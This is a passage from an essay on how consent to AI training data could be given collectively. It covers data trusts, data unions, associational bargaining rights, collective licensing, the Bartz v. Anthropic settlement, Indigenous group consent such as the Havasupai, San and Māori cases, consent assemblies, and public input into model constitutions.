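Delacroix and Lawrence set out a detailed version of this idea in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They borrow the trust, which English courts developed almost 700 years ago, partly for crusaders who had put their land in someone else's name before leaving and had no legal remedy when they came home. A trustee holds the land but has to manage it for somebody else's benefit.

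In a data trust, many people hand their legal rights over data to one trustee, and the data itself can stay where it is. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask a company for a copy of their data, move some of it to another service and, in certain cases, have it erased. Few people use these rights, and some large organisations told researchers that they had never received a request for access, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. The trustee can offer a developer access on certain terms and demand erasure if it disapproves of what the developer does.

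The trustee owes the members undivided loyalty, which is more than the reasonable care the law expects of most people. Trustees can draw a fee but can't otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests compete with the members'. If a member sues, the trustee has to prove that it acted properly. Delacroix and Lawrence therefore reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that technology companies should take on a limited duty of loyalty to users. A company that has to maximise profits for its shareholders can't also be wholly loyal to the people whose data it sells, just as a doctor can't be wholly loyal to her patients if she earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

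People would choose among many trusts. One might give data to medical researchers for free, another might seek the highest price, and a third might share as little as possible. Some would consult their members constantly, while others would leave decisions to the trustees. People could switch trusts if their views changed. A trust could also ease the scope problem. The voice actor who can't foresee everything a model might do with his voice could let a trustee judge each new use.

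Leaving a data trust can be difficult. Many household devices record several people at once, so it isn't obvious what data a departing member should get back. Delacroix and Lawrence leave each trust to set its own rules for this. AI training makes the problem worse. A departing member can take her rights elsewhere, but she can't easily remove her posts from a model already trained on them, so her choice of trust matters most before the first training deal.

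Delacroix and Lawrence also worry that only people who already think about their data would join, so trusts would strengthen those who least need it. They suggest publicly funded default trusts for people who make no choice, like workplace pensions, with frequent reminders that they can leave. They acknowledge that this is paternalistic and call for caution. Default enrolment would also change the basis of the trustee's authority, because people enrolled by the state haven't authorized the trustee themselves.

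### Cooperatives, unions and marketplaces

*Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) compares data trusts with several other kinds of intermediary, which differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and vote on how to run it. Driver's Seat, for example, pooled data from ride-share and delivery drivers to help them work out when and where they would earn most. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, collects health data for non-commercial research. A data union aims to bargain with a company that already has the data. The Dutch Datavakbond, for instance, wants to negotiate with Facebook and Google over how they use people's data in the EU. Marketplaces mostly exist to pay people for their data. Swash, a browser plug-in, sells its users' browsing data, shares the proceeds with them and lets them vote on some aspects of how it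 operates. Mozilla's Data Collective, which opened in November 2025, lets communities and organisations share the datasets they hold on terms they set.

Duncan is sympathetic to all of these but finds weaknesses in each. Cooperatives have to compete with firms that pay workers less and use data more aggressively. Marketplaces that put every decision to a vote would ask members to vote constantly on small questions, which is little better than constantly asking them to fill in consent forms. Data unions are mostly advocacy groups that no company has to recognise. Trusts faced a legal obstacle when Duncan wrote, because European law didn't allow people to delegate their data rights to a trustee.

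Policymakers have shown a lot of interest in data trusts, including at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, but there are few working examples. The one Duncan describes as functioning, at Johns Hopkins Medicine, governs how a hospital network shares information internally and with partners. That is useful, but patients didn't join it to have it bargain for them. A plan for a "Civic Data Trust" in Toronto ended when Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, abandoned the smart-city development the trust was meant to serve.

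In February 2026, researchers were still calling for trials of data trusts and cooperatives. Aplin, Arisi and Delacroix (2026), in *Building Sustainable Data Ecosystems for Generative AI*, a policy brief from King's College London, argue that even a well-designed opt-out leaves creators to find every copy of their work online, learn a different procedure for each site and pay for enforcement themselves. They want the British government to clarify the law on collective negotiation, pilot trusts or cooperatives in particular sectors, and ensure that creators without institutional backing have a voice, since existing organisations might otherwise do all the bargaining.

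### A legal duty to bargain

Even a large trust has little power if a developer can ignore it. Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Associational Data Rights*, propose American legislation to prevent this. Viljoen is one of the contributors, and the proposal treats data as something people produce together, much as her relational theory does. It would create three rights:

- People could form and join data rights associations, which would be non-profit and licensed by a regulator.
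- An association with enough members could require a company to bargain in good faith. If they reached no agreement, each side would submit a final offer, and arbitrators would choose between the two.
- Members could sue an association that failed in its duties of care, loyalty or disclosure.

An association could qualify with 25,000 members who use a company's product, or 25,000 who own copyrighted material. The company couldn't use members' data in its products, including AI models, without negotiated permission. Arbitration that imposes one side's offer in full discourages extreme demands, because a side that asks for too much risks having the other side's offer chosen.

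Cochrane and colleagues think the power to draft terms matters as much as the power to approve them. In 2009, Facebook began letting users vote on changes to its data policies, but few took part, and it ended the votes in 2012. Users could only accept or reject options Facebook had written, whereas an association could write its own terms. For example, it might agree with a company that members' conversations may be used to improve the company's assistant but not to train AI companions that simulate intimate relationships, and then audit the company's training data to check.

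The most original part of the proposal covers people who are not party to the deal. Someone whose interests a product foreseeably affects could join an association even if the product was built on somebody else's personal data. The man whose sister wrote about his illness could therefore join. Companies would also have to extend protective terms to similar people who belong to no association. For example, if one association won a ban on selling chatbot conversations to data brokers, everyone would get that protection by default, but only members would receive any payments it negotiated.

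The threshold of 25,000 is low for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and for a service with a billion it is one user in 40,000. That is enough to justify letting an association negotiate but not letting it speak for everybody else, and the proposal doesn't treat it as a mandate to do so. If too many associations wanted to negotiate with the same company, they would have to form coalitions. If the regulator put a coalition together, a final offer would need the support of a majority of its associations, or of associations representing 75% of the members, and two thirds of the associations in any one size group (small, medium or large) could block it.

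Funding is a weak point. Cochrane and colleagues would let associations charge the companies they bargain with, at rates the law could fix to prevent kickbacks. Even then, an association that depends on fees from completed deals has a reason to make deals its members would be better off refusing. Delacroix and Lawrence's stricter rule against conflicts of interest seems safer, though someone else would then have to pay the trustees.

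### Licences that cover non-members

Other arrangements bind people who never joined them. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society, which licenses works and collects royalties for its members, negotiates a licence for its members' works. If the society represents enough of the authors in a field, the law extends the licence to the field's other authors. Non-members can claim payment on the same terms and can usually opt out. The Nordic countries have used such licences since the 1960s, originally because broadcasters couldn't find every author and composer before a programme aired.

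An EU directive of 2019 allows member states to use extended collective licences, in which a collecting society licenses the works of non-members as well as members. They can do so only where asking each owner for permission would be too burdensome to make a licence likely. The society has to be representative, treat non-members equally and publicise the scheme, and owners must be able to withdraw their works at any time. Spain's culture ministry proposed such a scheme for AI training in late 2024, but dropped it early the next year after creators protested.

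Training only partly fits the directive's conditions. It easily meets the first condition, because nobody could ask millions of authors individually. But the right to withdraw at any time was designed for uses that can stop. A radio station can stop playing a song, but withdrawing a novel after training doesn't undo what the model learned from it. An extended licence for training would therefore need a long notice period before training began.

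In a 2016 case about a French scheme for digitising out-of-print books, the EU's highest court accepted that an author's consent can be implicit, but only if the author has actually been told about the planned use and how to stop it. Hyams sets much the same condition. A retired poet who never saw an announcement in a trade magazine has therefore not consented by staying silent.

### The settlement in Bartz v. Anthropic

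The largest test so far of binding authors who stay silent was an American class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. According to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the first judge in the case found that training chatbots on copyrighted books wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books.

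Owners of those books could claim a share, object, or opt out and keep the right to sue. Anyone who did nothing was bound by the settlement. Owners had until 9 February 2026 to opt out, and those who did had another month to opt back in, according to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. Claims closed on 30 March.

A new judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 books. AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC* reports that 440,490 of the 482,460 books were claimed. Owners therefore claimed about 91.3% of the books and withdrew about 0.4%. Nobody claimed or withdrew the remaining 8.3%, roughly 40,000 books.

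Several people appealed after the approval (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). The first payments, of $2,203.56 a book, went out in the week of 23 November (Faisal, *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, 2026). They amount to about 70% of each award, and the rest is due once Anthropic has paid the remaining money into the fund.

In the settlement, the owners released only their claims over Anthropic's past use of the listed pirated copies, up to 25 August 2025. They gave up much less than people sometimes imply by calling the settlement payment for training. The release doesn't cover future training, the model's outputs or books that the company acquired lawfully, and it doesn't license any later use. Staying in the class therefore didn't authorize Anthropic to train its next model on an author's book. Opting out didn't remove the book from the previous model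 either.

### What could justify binding the silent

Consent is hardest to establish for the 40,000 unclaimed books. Some of their owners probably knew about the settlement and didn't care, and their silence might count as consent. Others may have died, moved or thrown away the notice as junk mail. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's recap of the final approval hearing (2026) reports that the parties were still arguing at the hearing in May about whether to honour late opt-outs. An author whose opt-out is rejected for arriving a week late is bound by a deal she expressly refused, so the deal doesn't bind her by consent.

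The high claim rate is good evidence that most owners wanted the money, but it doesn't establish that the silent owners would have agreed to the settlement if someone had reached them. Claims stayed open for seven weeks after the opt-out deadline, and by then even an author who thought the settlement disgraceful had no reason to turn down $3,000. Even if the silent owners would have agreed, that isn't the same as their agreement. A surgeon may rely on what a patient would have agreed to when the patient is unconscious and the operation can't wait, but not when the patient just hasn't replied yet.

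A better justification is that most of these owners would otherwise have got nothing. Suing a large company alone can cost far more than $3,000, and Anthropic would hardly have paid $1.5 billion to settle with three authors while half a million other claims stayed open. A court also checked the terms, heard objections and approved the deal as "fair, reasonable, and adequate". These reasons support the legitimacy of letting a court bind people, within limits, for their own benefit, and they would apply even if nobody had filed a claim form.

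They are also much stronger for past wrongs than for future uses. Money is an ordinary remedy for a book that a company has already pirated, but a licence for future training would take away the owner's chance to refuse. An American court made a similar distinction in 2011, when it rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell access to millions of out-of-print books unless their owners objected. The judge suggested that many of the concerns would disappear if owners had to opt in. Extended collective licensing has the same problem because it covers owners who have not opted in, although a legislature has more authority than a private settlement to impose such terms.

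The settlement also shows how little an intermediary has to consider anyone outside its group. The court declined to hear objections from people who weren't in the class, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026). That is reasonable in a lawsuit about who owns which books, but it means we can't tell from the approval whether the deal was fair to a junior copywriter who competes with Claude, or to an author whose pirated book wasn't on the list.

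### One large trust or many small ones

The strongest case for intermediaries is that they can make up for individuals' lack of information and bargaining power. A union for the thousand illustrators could compare the $50 licence with the $5,000 a year that each stood to lose, and reject the offer for all of them. If the developer couldn't build the model without them, they would keep their income.

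Members of one organisation don't always want the same thing, however. Duncan notes that trustees of financial trusts who serve beneficiaries with conflicting interests may be sued whatever they do, and make worse decisions as a result. Authors and publishers in the Bartz class have conflicting interests too. In October 2026, an association of textbook authors complained to the judge that the process for settling disputes over who gets the money was confusing and favoured publishers, according to PayAuthors' report on its letter (2026). That is one side's allegation, but the conflict is real, because authors and publishers are dividing the same money. A trustee for Maya, Jonas and Petra would have an even harder job, because each wants a different kind of training and the trustee couldn't choose between them by being loyal to all three.

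Delacroix and Lawrence's solution is to let the three join different trusts, but this weakens every trust's bargaining position. Suppose a second union represents hobbyists, who have no drawing income to lose. It accepts the $50, and if its members' drawings are good enough to train on, the professionals lose their $5,000 anyway, even though neither union has betrayed its members. Having different trusts lets each one represent its members faithfully, but it also lets the developer go to another trust when one refuses.

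Defenders can reply that trusts should have wider membership. Delacroix and Lawrence expect the most successful trusts to reflect the aspirations of a large part of the population, and such trusts would have more influence over companies. They would also have to count more of the effects of selling data. Rosa's data, for example, is so similar to Tom's that it exposes him. A trust that served both would have to ask for at least 1.06 for her data, to cover her loss of 0.25 and his of 0.81. The platform would gain only 0.905 from the data, so it wouldn't buy. If their data were less alike, with a correlation of 0.5, their losses would total 0.50 and the platform would gain 0.625. The trust could then sell her data at a price between the two and pay Tom for his loss, even though he had shared nothing.

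This improves on separate consent, but it depends on Rosa staying. At the higher correlation, the platform could offer her 0.40 to deal with it directly, which would leave her better off than staying in a trust that refuses to sell. A voluntary trust is therefore likely to lose the members whose sales do the most harm to the others. Cochrane and colleagues would forbid companies to pay people to stay out of associations. Rosa could still join an association that wants to sell, so they would also let an association sue another over deals that unreasonably harm its own members. That might work, but an arbitrator would then decide which harms to Tom are unreasonable, and neither Rosa nor Tom would have consented to the decision.

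A trust gets its powers from the people who join, however large it grows. Delacroix and Lawrence require trustees to check that the data people bring is theirs to give, but they don't claim to have solved the problem of data that belongs to several people. For genetic data, they suggest family trusts, in which one person entrusts their genome for the benefit of their relatives. The woman who wrote about her brother's illness could set up something similar, with a trustee who had to consider his interests before letting anyone train on the story. This would protect him better than her signature alone, but he still wouldn't have agreed. If he wanted the story kept out of every model, a loyal trustee might overrule him because they thought a medical model would do him good.

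## Bodies that consent on behalf of a group

A data trust represents only the people who join it, but a tribe or a town usually has a council that decides some matters for all its members, including those who voted for other candidates. If a model affects people as a group, perhaps the developer should ask such a body for consent, and perhaps someone should create one for groups that have none.

### Free, prior and informed consent

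Indigenous peoples have done the most to develop the idea that a body can consent on behalf of a group. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, requires governments to consult an Indigenous people before taking measures that may affect it, to obtain its free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody threatened or bribed the people who gave it, prior if they gave it while a refusal could still stop the plan, and informed if they knew what the plan involved. Individual consent has to meet similar conditions, but under the Declaration a people consents as a whole, through representatives it chooses by its own procedures.

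Governments disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The Declaration forbids them to move a people off its land without its consent. For most other measures, they only have to consult in good faith in order to obtain consent, and some take this to mean that they must seek consent but can proceed without it. A developer that took the same view could consult a people, be refused and start training anyway. The Declaration also recognises rights over oral traditions, literature and genetic resources, all of which can end up in training data, but its duties fall mainly on governments.

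### Blood samples from the Havasupai

Around 1990, two researchers at Arizona State University collected hundreds of blood samples from the Havasupai, a tribe that lives in the Grand Canyon, according to a 2010 joint statement by the tribe and the Arizona Board of Regents. The research was about diabetes, which is common in the tribe. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* reports that donors believed they "might get a cure". The form they signed referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders.

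In 2003, the Havasupai learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, subjects that the Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. One student's thesis used the DNA to argue that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia across the Bering Strait. The Havasupai teach that their people began in the Grand Canyon, and according to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, that teaching is the basis of their sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians. In 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and return the samples.

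The thesis was as much about Havasupai who gave no blood as about those who did. If those who gave none had a claim against the study, the donors could not have waived it for them. But the donors also had an ordinary complaint of their own, because they thought they were helping with diabetes research, so the case is weaker evidence for group consent than it may seem. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, treat it as raising the question of what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples for later, unrelated studies, which is the scope problem again.

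To separate the tribe's objection from the donors', suppose every donor had read and signed a form that listed research on migration. A defender of group consent has to say that the tribe could still object. This is plausible if the finding could weaken the tribe's claim to its land. It is harder to defend if the finding only contradicts a belief, since an archaeologist could reach the same conclusion from old tools, and few people would say she needed the tribe's permission to publish it. No court resolved this question. A federal judge dismissed several of the legal claims, including lack of informed consent, and the parties later settled.

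### The San code

In March 2017, leaders of three San groups in South Africa issued the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2017) for people who want to study them. The code requires respect for the community as well as for individuals, and one of its complaints is that genetics researchers had avoided San leaders. In GroundUp's *San Council launches code of ethics for researchers*, Roger Chennells, a lawyer for the San, describes a study in Namibia for which the researcher got consent, through a translator, from "four old people". The resulting paper contained pejorative remarks about the San, and Chennells says the four had not consented to what the researchers did.

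Under the code, researchers have to work with the San from the first idea to publication, and shouldn't assume the San will approve. The South African San Council manages the process. Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the code, asked researchers to come "through the door, not the window". The San may refuse to work with institutions whose researchers break the rules, and in extreme cases may publish the researchers' names in a "black book".

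These penalties give the Council some power over an anthropologist who needs San people to talk to her, but hardly any over an AI developer who finds old recordings of San speech on the internet. The Council also can't approve research outside South Africa, according to TRUST's *The San Code of Research Ethics*. The leaders who issued the code represented about 8,000 people, according to The Scientist's *San People Write Ethical Code for Research*. About 130,000 San live in five countries, so the leaders spoke for roughly 6% of them. Yet a genetic study of those 8,000 could reveal a good deal about the rest.

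### Māori speech data

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes (RNZ, 2024). It needed a lot of recorded speech to build software that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* recounts that the broadcaster first explained the project to elders and recorded them. It then ran a public campaign, and more than 2,500 people signed up within ten days. They read over 200,000 phrases and produced more than 300 hours of speech. The software now transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy.

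Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* makes the organisation the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recordings. It may use them to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that fit Māori values and help revive the language. So each speaker consents to being recorded, and a body that answers to the tribes controls how the recordings are used. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, Te Hiku connects this guardianship with data sovereignty, the idea that a people should control data about itself.

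The arrangement resembles a data trust, except that its authority doesn't come only from the speakers. Kukutai (2024) notes that the law treats the language as a taonga, a treasure that belongs to the Māori people. On that view, a speaker can give away a recording of her own voice but not the language. But five northern tribes aren't the whole Māori people either. This matters little for the recordings, because the speakers chose to hand them over under the licence. It would matter more if Te Hiku made a deal that affected how every AI model spoke te reo, since a tribe further south with its own dialect might want different terms.

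*Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a newer project, a synthetic voice based on a speaker called Katipa. Keegan, the researcher in charge, has not released the model publicly and is discussing with Katipa's three tribes how they could become its guardians. Making the speaker's own tribes the guardians seems a better fit, but like Te Hiku's licence, it would only restrain people who get the data or the model from the guardians, and not a company that scrapes Māori websites without accepting any licence.

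### Trials that randomize whole communities

Medical researchers sometimes study treatments that individuals can't avoid by refusing, such as fluoridated water or a television campaign against smoking. In a cluster randomized trial, they assign whole villages, schools or hospitals at random to receive a treatment or go without it, then compare the results.

Under the *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), researchers should get permission from a gatekeeper, such as a school principal or a village leader, before enrolling a group in a trial that could substantially affect the group's interests. The gatekeeper must hold an office with the power to make such decisions, and the group's members must recognise that power. The head of the platform with 1,000 users clearly meets the first condition but probably not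 the second, since the 200 who refused are unlikely to accept that he can decide this for them.

A legitimate gatekeeper still can't consent for the members. Weijer and colleagues point out that someone who consents for another person should know that person's values well, and that we normally allow this only when the person can't decide. A school principal doesn't know every pupil's family that well, and the parents can decide for themselves. The principal's permission therefore supplements individual consent rather than replacing it.

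That leaves the television campaign, where asking everyone isn't feasible. Here an independent ethics committee may waive consent, but only if the risks are no greater than those of daily life. The committee decides that the study can go ahead without the residents' consent, and here too the mayor doesn't consent for them. Most AI training has no such committee, and one that applied this rule would struggle to approve a general-purpose model that talks to people about suicide.

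*Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 publications that discuss the guidance and found 24 questions that it leaves unclear or unanswered, including when a gatekeeper may refuse and what researchers owe to bystanders. In a trial that releases mosquitoes to fight dengue, people who give blood samples are participants, but neighbours whom the mosquitoes also affect are not. The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman argues that bystanders deserve protection too, partly because harming them could destroy the cooperation that research depends on. The illustrator who has never visited the platform is in the neighbours' position, so medical ethics has no settled answer about what she is owed.

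### Consent assemblies

Tribal councils and school principals have authority before any researcher arrives, and they remain to answer complaints after the researcher leaves. But most people affected by a model have no existing authority that could consent to its training on their behalf. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Lin Kyi, Paul Gölz, Robin Berjon and Asia Biega propose creating one, which they call a consent assembly. It is a mini-public, a randomly selected and demographically balanced group that studies a question before answering it.

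A regulator, or a company that wants to use people's data, would submit a written request describing the plan and its likely effects. A neutral organisation, such as a national data protection authority, would run the assembly. Existing mini-publics typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random, then draw 30 to 200 members by lot from those who volunteer, so that the panel resembles the population. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy and hold separate assemblies for groups that face particular risks.

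The members would hear from and question the company and independent lawyers and engineers. They would then deliberate with a facilitator, in small groups and in full sessions, and could negotiate conditions with the company. Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as training image generators, because a separate assembly for every company would mean far too many assemblies.

Recommendations would need the support of at least 75% of the members to go forward. The assembly could accept the plan, accept it on conditions or reject it. If the assembly rejected the plan, the company would have to revise it and put it to another assembly. Changes in technology or the law would also require a new assembly, with new members.

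Kyi and colleagues take the 75% threshold from existing mini-publics rather than from a theory of how many members of a group must consent. They don't explain what happens if 60% of members want to accept a plan and 40% want to reject it, so neither side reaches the threshold. As with a unanimity rule, a deadlock would presumably favour a company that has already trained its model.

Luck would also matter near the threshold. Suppose 70% of the population would accept a plan if they had time to study it. A random panel of 100 would still reach 75% approval about one time in six, if its members decided independently. If the company could put the same plan to four panels in turn, there is about a 51% chance that at least one would approve it. Regulators should therefore require a real change to the plan before they allow a second request.

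### An assembly that refuses

In one of the paper's two scenarios, a start-up wants users' images for AI training and offers to pay the platforms for them. The platforms would share only the images of users who once agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but they aren't sure that this consent covers generative AI, so they ask for an assembly. Because photographs often show people who have no account, the assembly includes people who never used the platforms. The data protection authority also holds a separate assembly of women and racialized people because of how AI systems have affected them.

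The assembly refuses. Many of its members think the original consent is invalid for this purpose, since users couldn't have known that such a technology would exist. If the platforms later want to share images that people uploaded after learning about generative AI, they can ask another assembly.

Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome using speculative design, in which researchers imagine a possible future in detail to work out what it would require. An outside expert on mini-publics checked whether the scenarios were realistic, but nobody convened an assembly, so the refusal isn't evidence of how real people would decide. In the other scenario, the imagined members let websites use browsing data to improve their design but not to run experiments with advertisements.

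The invented members also answer a fairly easy question, which is whether an old tick box covers a new technology. A court could decide that. An assembly would be more useful if every image came from someone who had clearly agreed, and the remaining question was whether the public should have to live with the generator.

Real mini-publics provide some evidence that such a body could work. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of European citizens' assemblies on energy and climate, in which 75% of the proposed policies had more than 90% support and 90% of them had more than 70% support. They also cite a review by John Dryzek and others, which found that mini-publics deliberate well, can overcome polarization and are hard for elites to manipulate. In a study of shared sensing devices, people who negotiated privacy settings reached agreement in 97.5% of cases, in just over three minutes.

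These agreement rates probably overstate how well the method would work for AI training. Members of climate assemblies often help to draft the proposals and can drop unpopular ones before the final vote, whereas a company's request to train on photographs would come from outside, backed by money. The settings of a shared device matter much less than climate proposals or a request like that.

### Lafont's objection

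Even an assembly that deliberates well may lack the authority to decide for everyone else. Lafont argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that giving a mini-public the power to decide would require other citizens to defer to it blindly, by which she means deferring without reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the same information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but a voter who picks a candidate who shares her values does not, even if she knows nothing about the bills the candidate will vote on.

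Supporters of mini-publics say we should trust them because their members are ordinary people and have studied the question. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that neither reason justifies letting them decide. A panel of experts would often be better if knowledge is what matters. Studying the question also often changes the members' minds, which undermines the claim that they think like everyone else. An illustrator at home might trust a panel because it includes another illustrator, but after several weekends with the start-up's engineers, the illustrator on the panel may no longer think like the one at home.

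The political theorist Jane Mansbridge replies that deference to a body isn't blind if people have authorized it and can withdraw that authority. Lafont answers that citizens who freely hand all decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can change their minds later. That is a good answer about self-government, but Mansbridge has a point on the narrower question of whether people have consented to the body's decisions. Her point wouldn't help a consent assembly much, though, because hardly anyone outside the assembly would have authorized it.

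The philosopher Robert Goodin offers another reply, based on a mathematical result that majority rule, under certain conditions, gives each person their way more often than any other rule. Lafont agrees that someone who defers to the majority for that reason isn't deferring blindly. A 75% threshold strengthens this reply, because if three quarters of a representative panel accept a plan after studying it, a person picked at random from the population would have had roughly a 75% chance of accepting it too.

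But people usually know something about how they differ from the rest of the population. A professional illustrator can guess that she would have been among the other 25%, so the general odds give her no reason to defer. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest for people with unusual interests, who often have the most to lose.

Lafont would keep mini-publics but not let them make the final decision. In Ireland, mini-publics recommended legalising same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then decided both in referendums. The assemblies that Kyi and colleagues propose would also mostly advise. Regulators and companies that ignored their recommendations would have to explain why, and individuals could opt out. This meets much of Lafont's objection, but it also makes "consent" a misleading name, because if a regulator follows the assembly's advice and permits the training, the authority comes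 from the regulator.

### Disagreement inside the group

Councils and elders also have to show that they speak for the people they claim to represent. In Down To Earth's *The San people of southern Africa*, the researcher Stasja Koot says a colleague in South Africa met people who claimed to represent a community and wanted to dictate whom she could interview. Koot adds that many San don't know that research codes exist. Members' interests can also conflict. In one part of Namibia, research may support wildlife management that creates jobs in tourism, while other San there complain of limits on hunting, small farms and livestock. A council that approves the research because it benefits the community is favoring some members' interests over others'.

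San leaders could reply that bypassing a council is worse, because it lets researchers look for the few people most likely to say yes. They could add that every country has some citizens who dislike its government, and this doesn't entitle a foreign company to ignore its laws. Both replies are fair if most San accept the council's authority, but much less so if most of them have never heard of it.

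Even a council that most members accept will sometimes overrule a dissenting member. Under the rule for community trials, researchers still need her own consent, so she can refuse when the council has agreed. An opt-out from a consent assembly's decision would likewise let her keep her photographs out of training, but it would not protect her from the model's effects.

It is harder to know what to do when a member wants to agree and the council has refused. Suppose a young San woman wants to tell a researcher her life story. The council may dislike what she will say, but the story is mostly hers, and a veto would silence her. If she wants to give her genome to a company, the council has a much better case for a veto, because the genome also reveals things about relatives who may object. Recordings of her speech fall in between. They could help a company imitate her community's language without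 the community's permission, but also help build an assistant that speaks to her children in that language. Te Hiku's approach suits such recordings fairly well, because she would decide whether to be recorded and the guardian would decide which companies could use the recordings.

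## Public input into the values of AI models

A tribe that controls its recordings can decide who trains on them, but it has no say in what a company's chatbot tells the tribe's teenagers about suicide. Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave, though the developers still choose the data and decide whether to train. If the 700 permissions on the platform cover only those users' own posts, perhaps a public that helped choose the model's values could authorize what those permissions don't cover.

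Somebody has to choose the defaults, so it seems fair to ask the people who will live with them.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a sample of Americans to write principles for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues write that they believe the resulting language model was the first trained on principles collected from the public.

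A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the firm's tools couldn't track. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people add short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each one. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before writing their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, but did not discuss them with one another.

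The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant. Polis groups people who vote alike, and it found two groups. To choose among the statements, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose the groups had 800 and 200 members. A statement backed by 99% of the large group and 50% of the small one would have 89% support overall but score only 0.50. A statement backed by 86% of each group would score 0.74, although fewer people agreed with it.

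This protects a minority from being outvoted only if the minority is large and distinctive enough to form its own group. The few professional illustrators in a sample of 1,002 would probably have been spread across both groups, where their objections would hardly have affected the scores.

To set a cutoff, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution Anthropic was already using for Claude and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cutoff at 0.723. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues describe these steps as subjective. Another team could have used the same votes to write a noticeably different constitution.

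### How the public's model differed

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The models did about equally well on language and math tests. On a test for stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including age, religion and disability. It also answered some questions that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

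Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They saw a small difference in harm, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons, but it is unclear which model was less harmful because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table.

On political questions, the public's model resembled every group of Americans less than the other model did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give opinions more often. This need not conflict with what the public wanted, since people can want a chatbot to stay out of politics without wanting it to agree with them politically.

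These results show that public principles needn't make a model worse. They are weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether it followed its constitution. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. Nearly everyone can agree that a chatbot should be honest and kind, but people disagree about how it should tell someone that their novel is bad.

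### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to it. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published that August, compared the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

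Each participant saw five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts and used AI models to write the answers. It then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec, which the participants didn't read.

On average, people agreed with that model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain the agreement. We also can't tell from an average whether the disagreements were spread evenly or mostly involved the same people.

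OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by hand and some by a reasoning model, and put them through internal review. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, without checking the final proposals with the participants.

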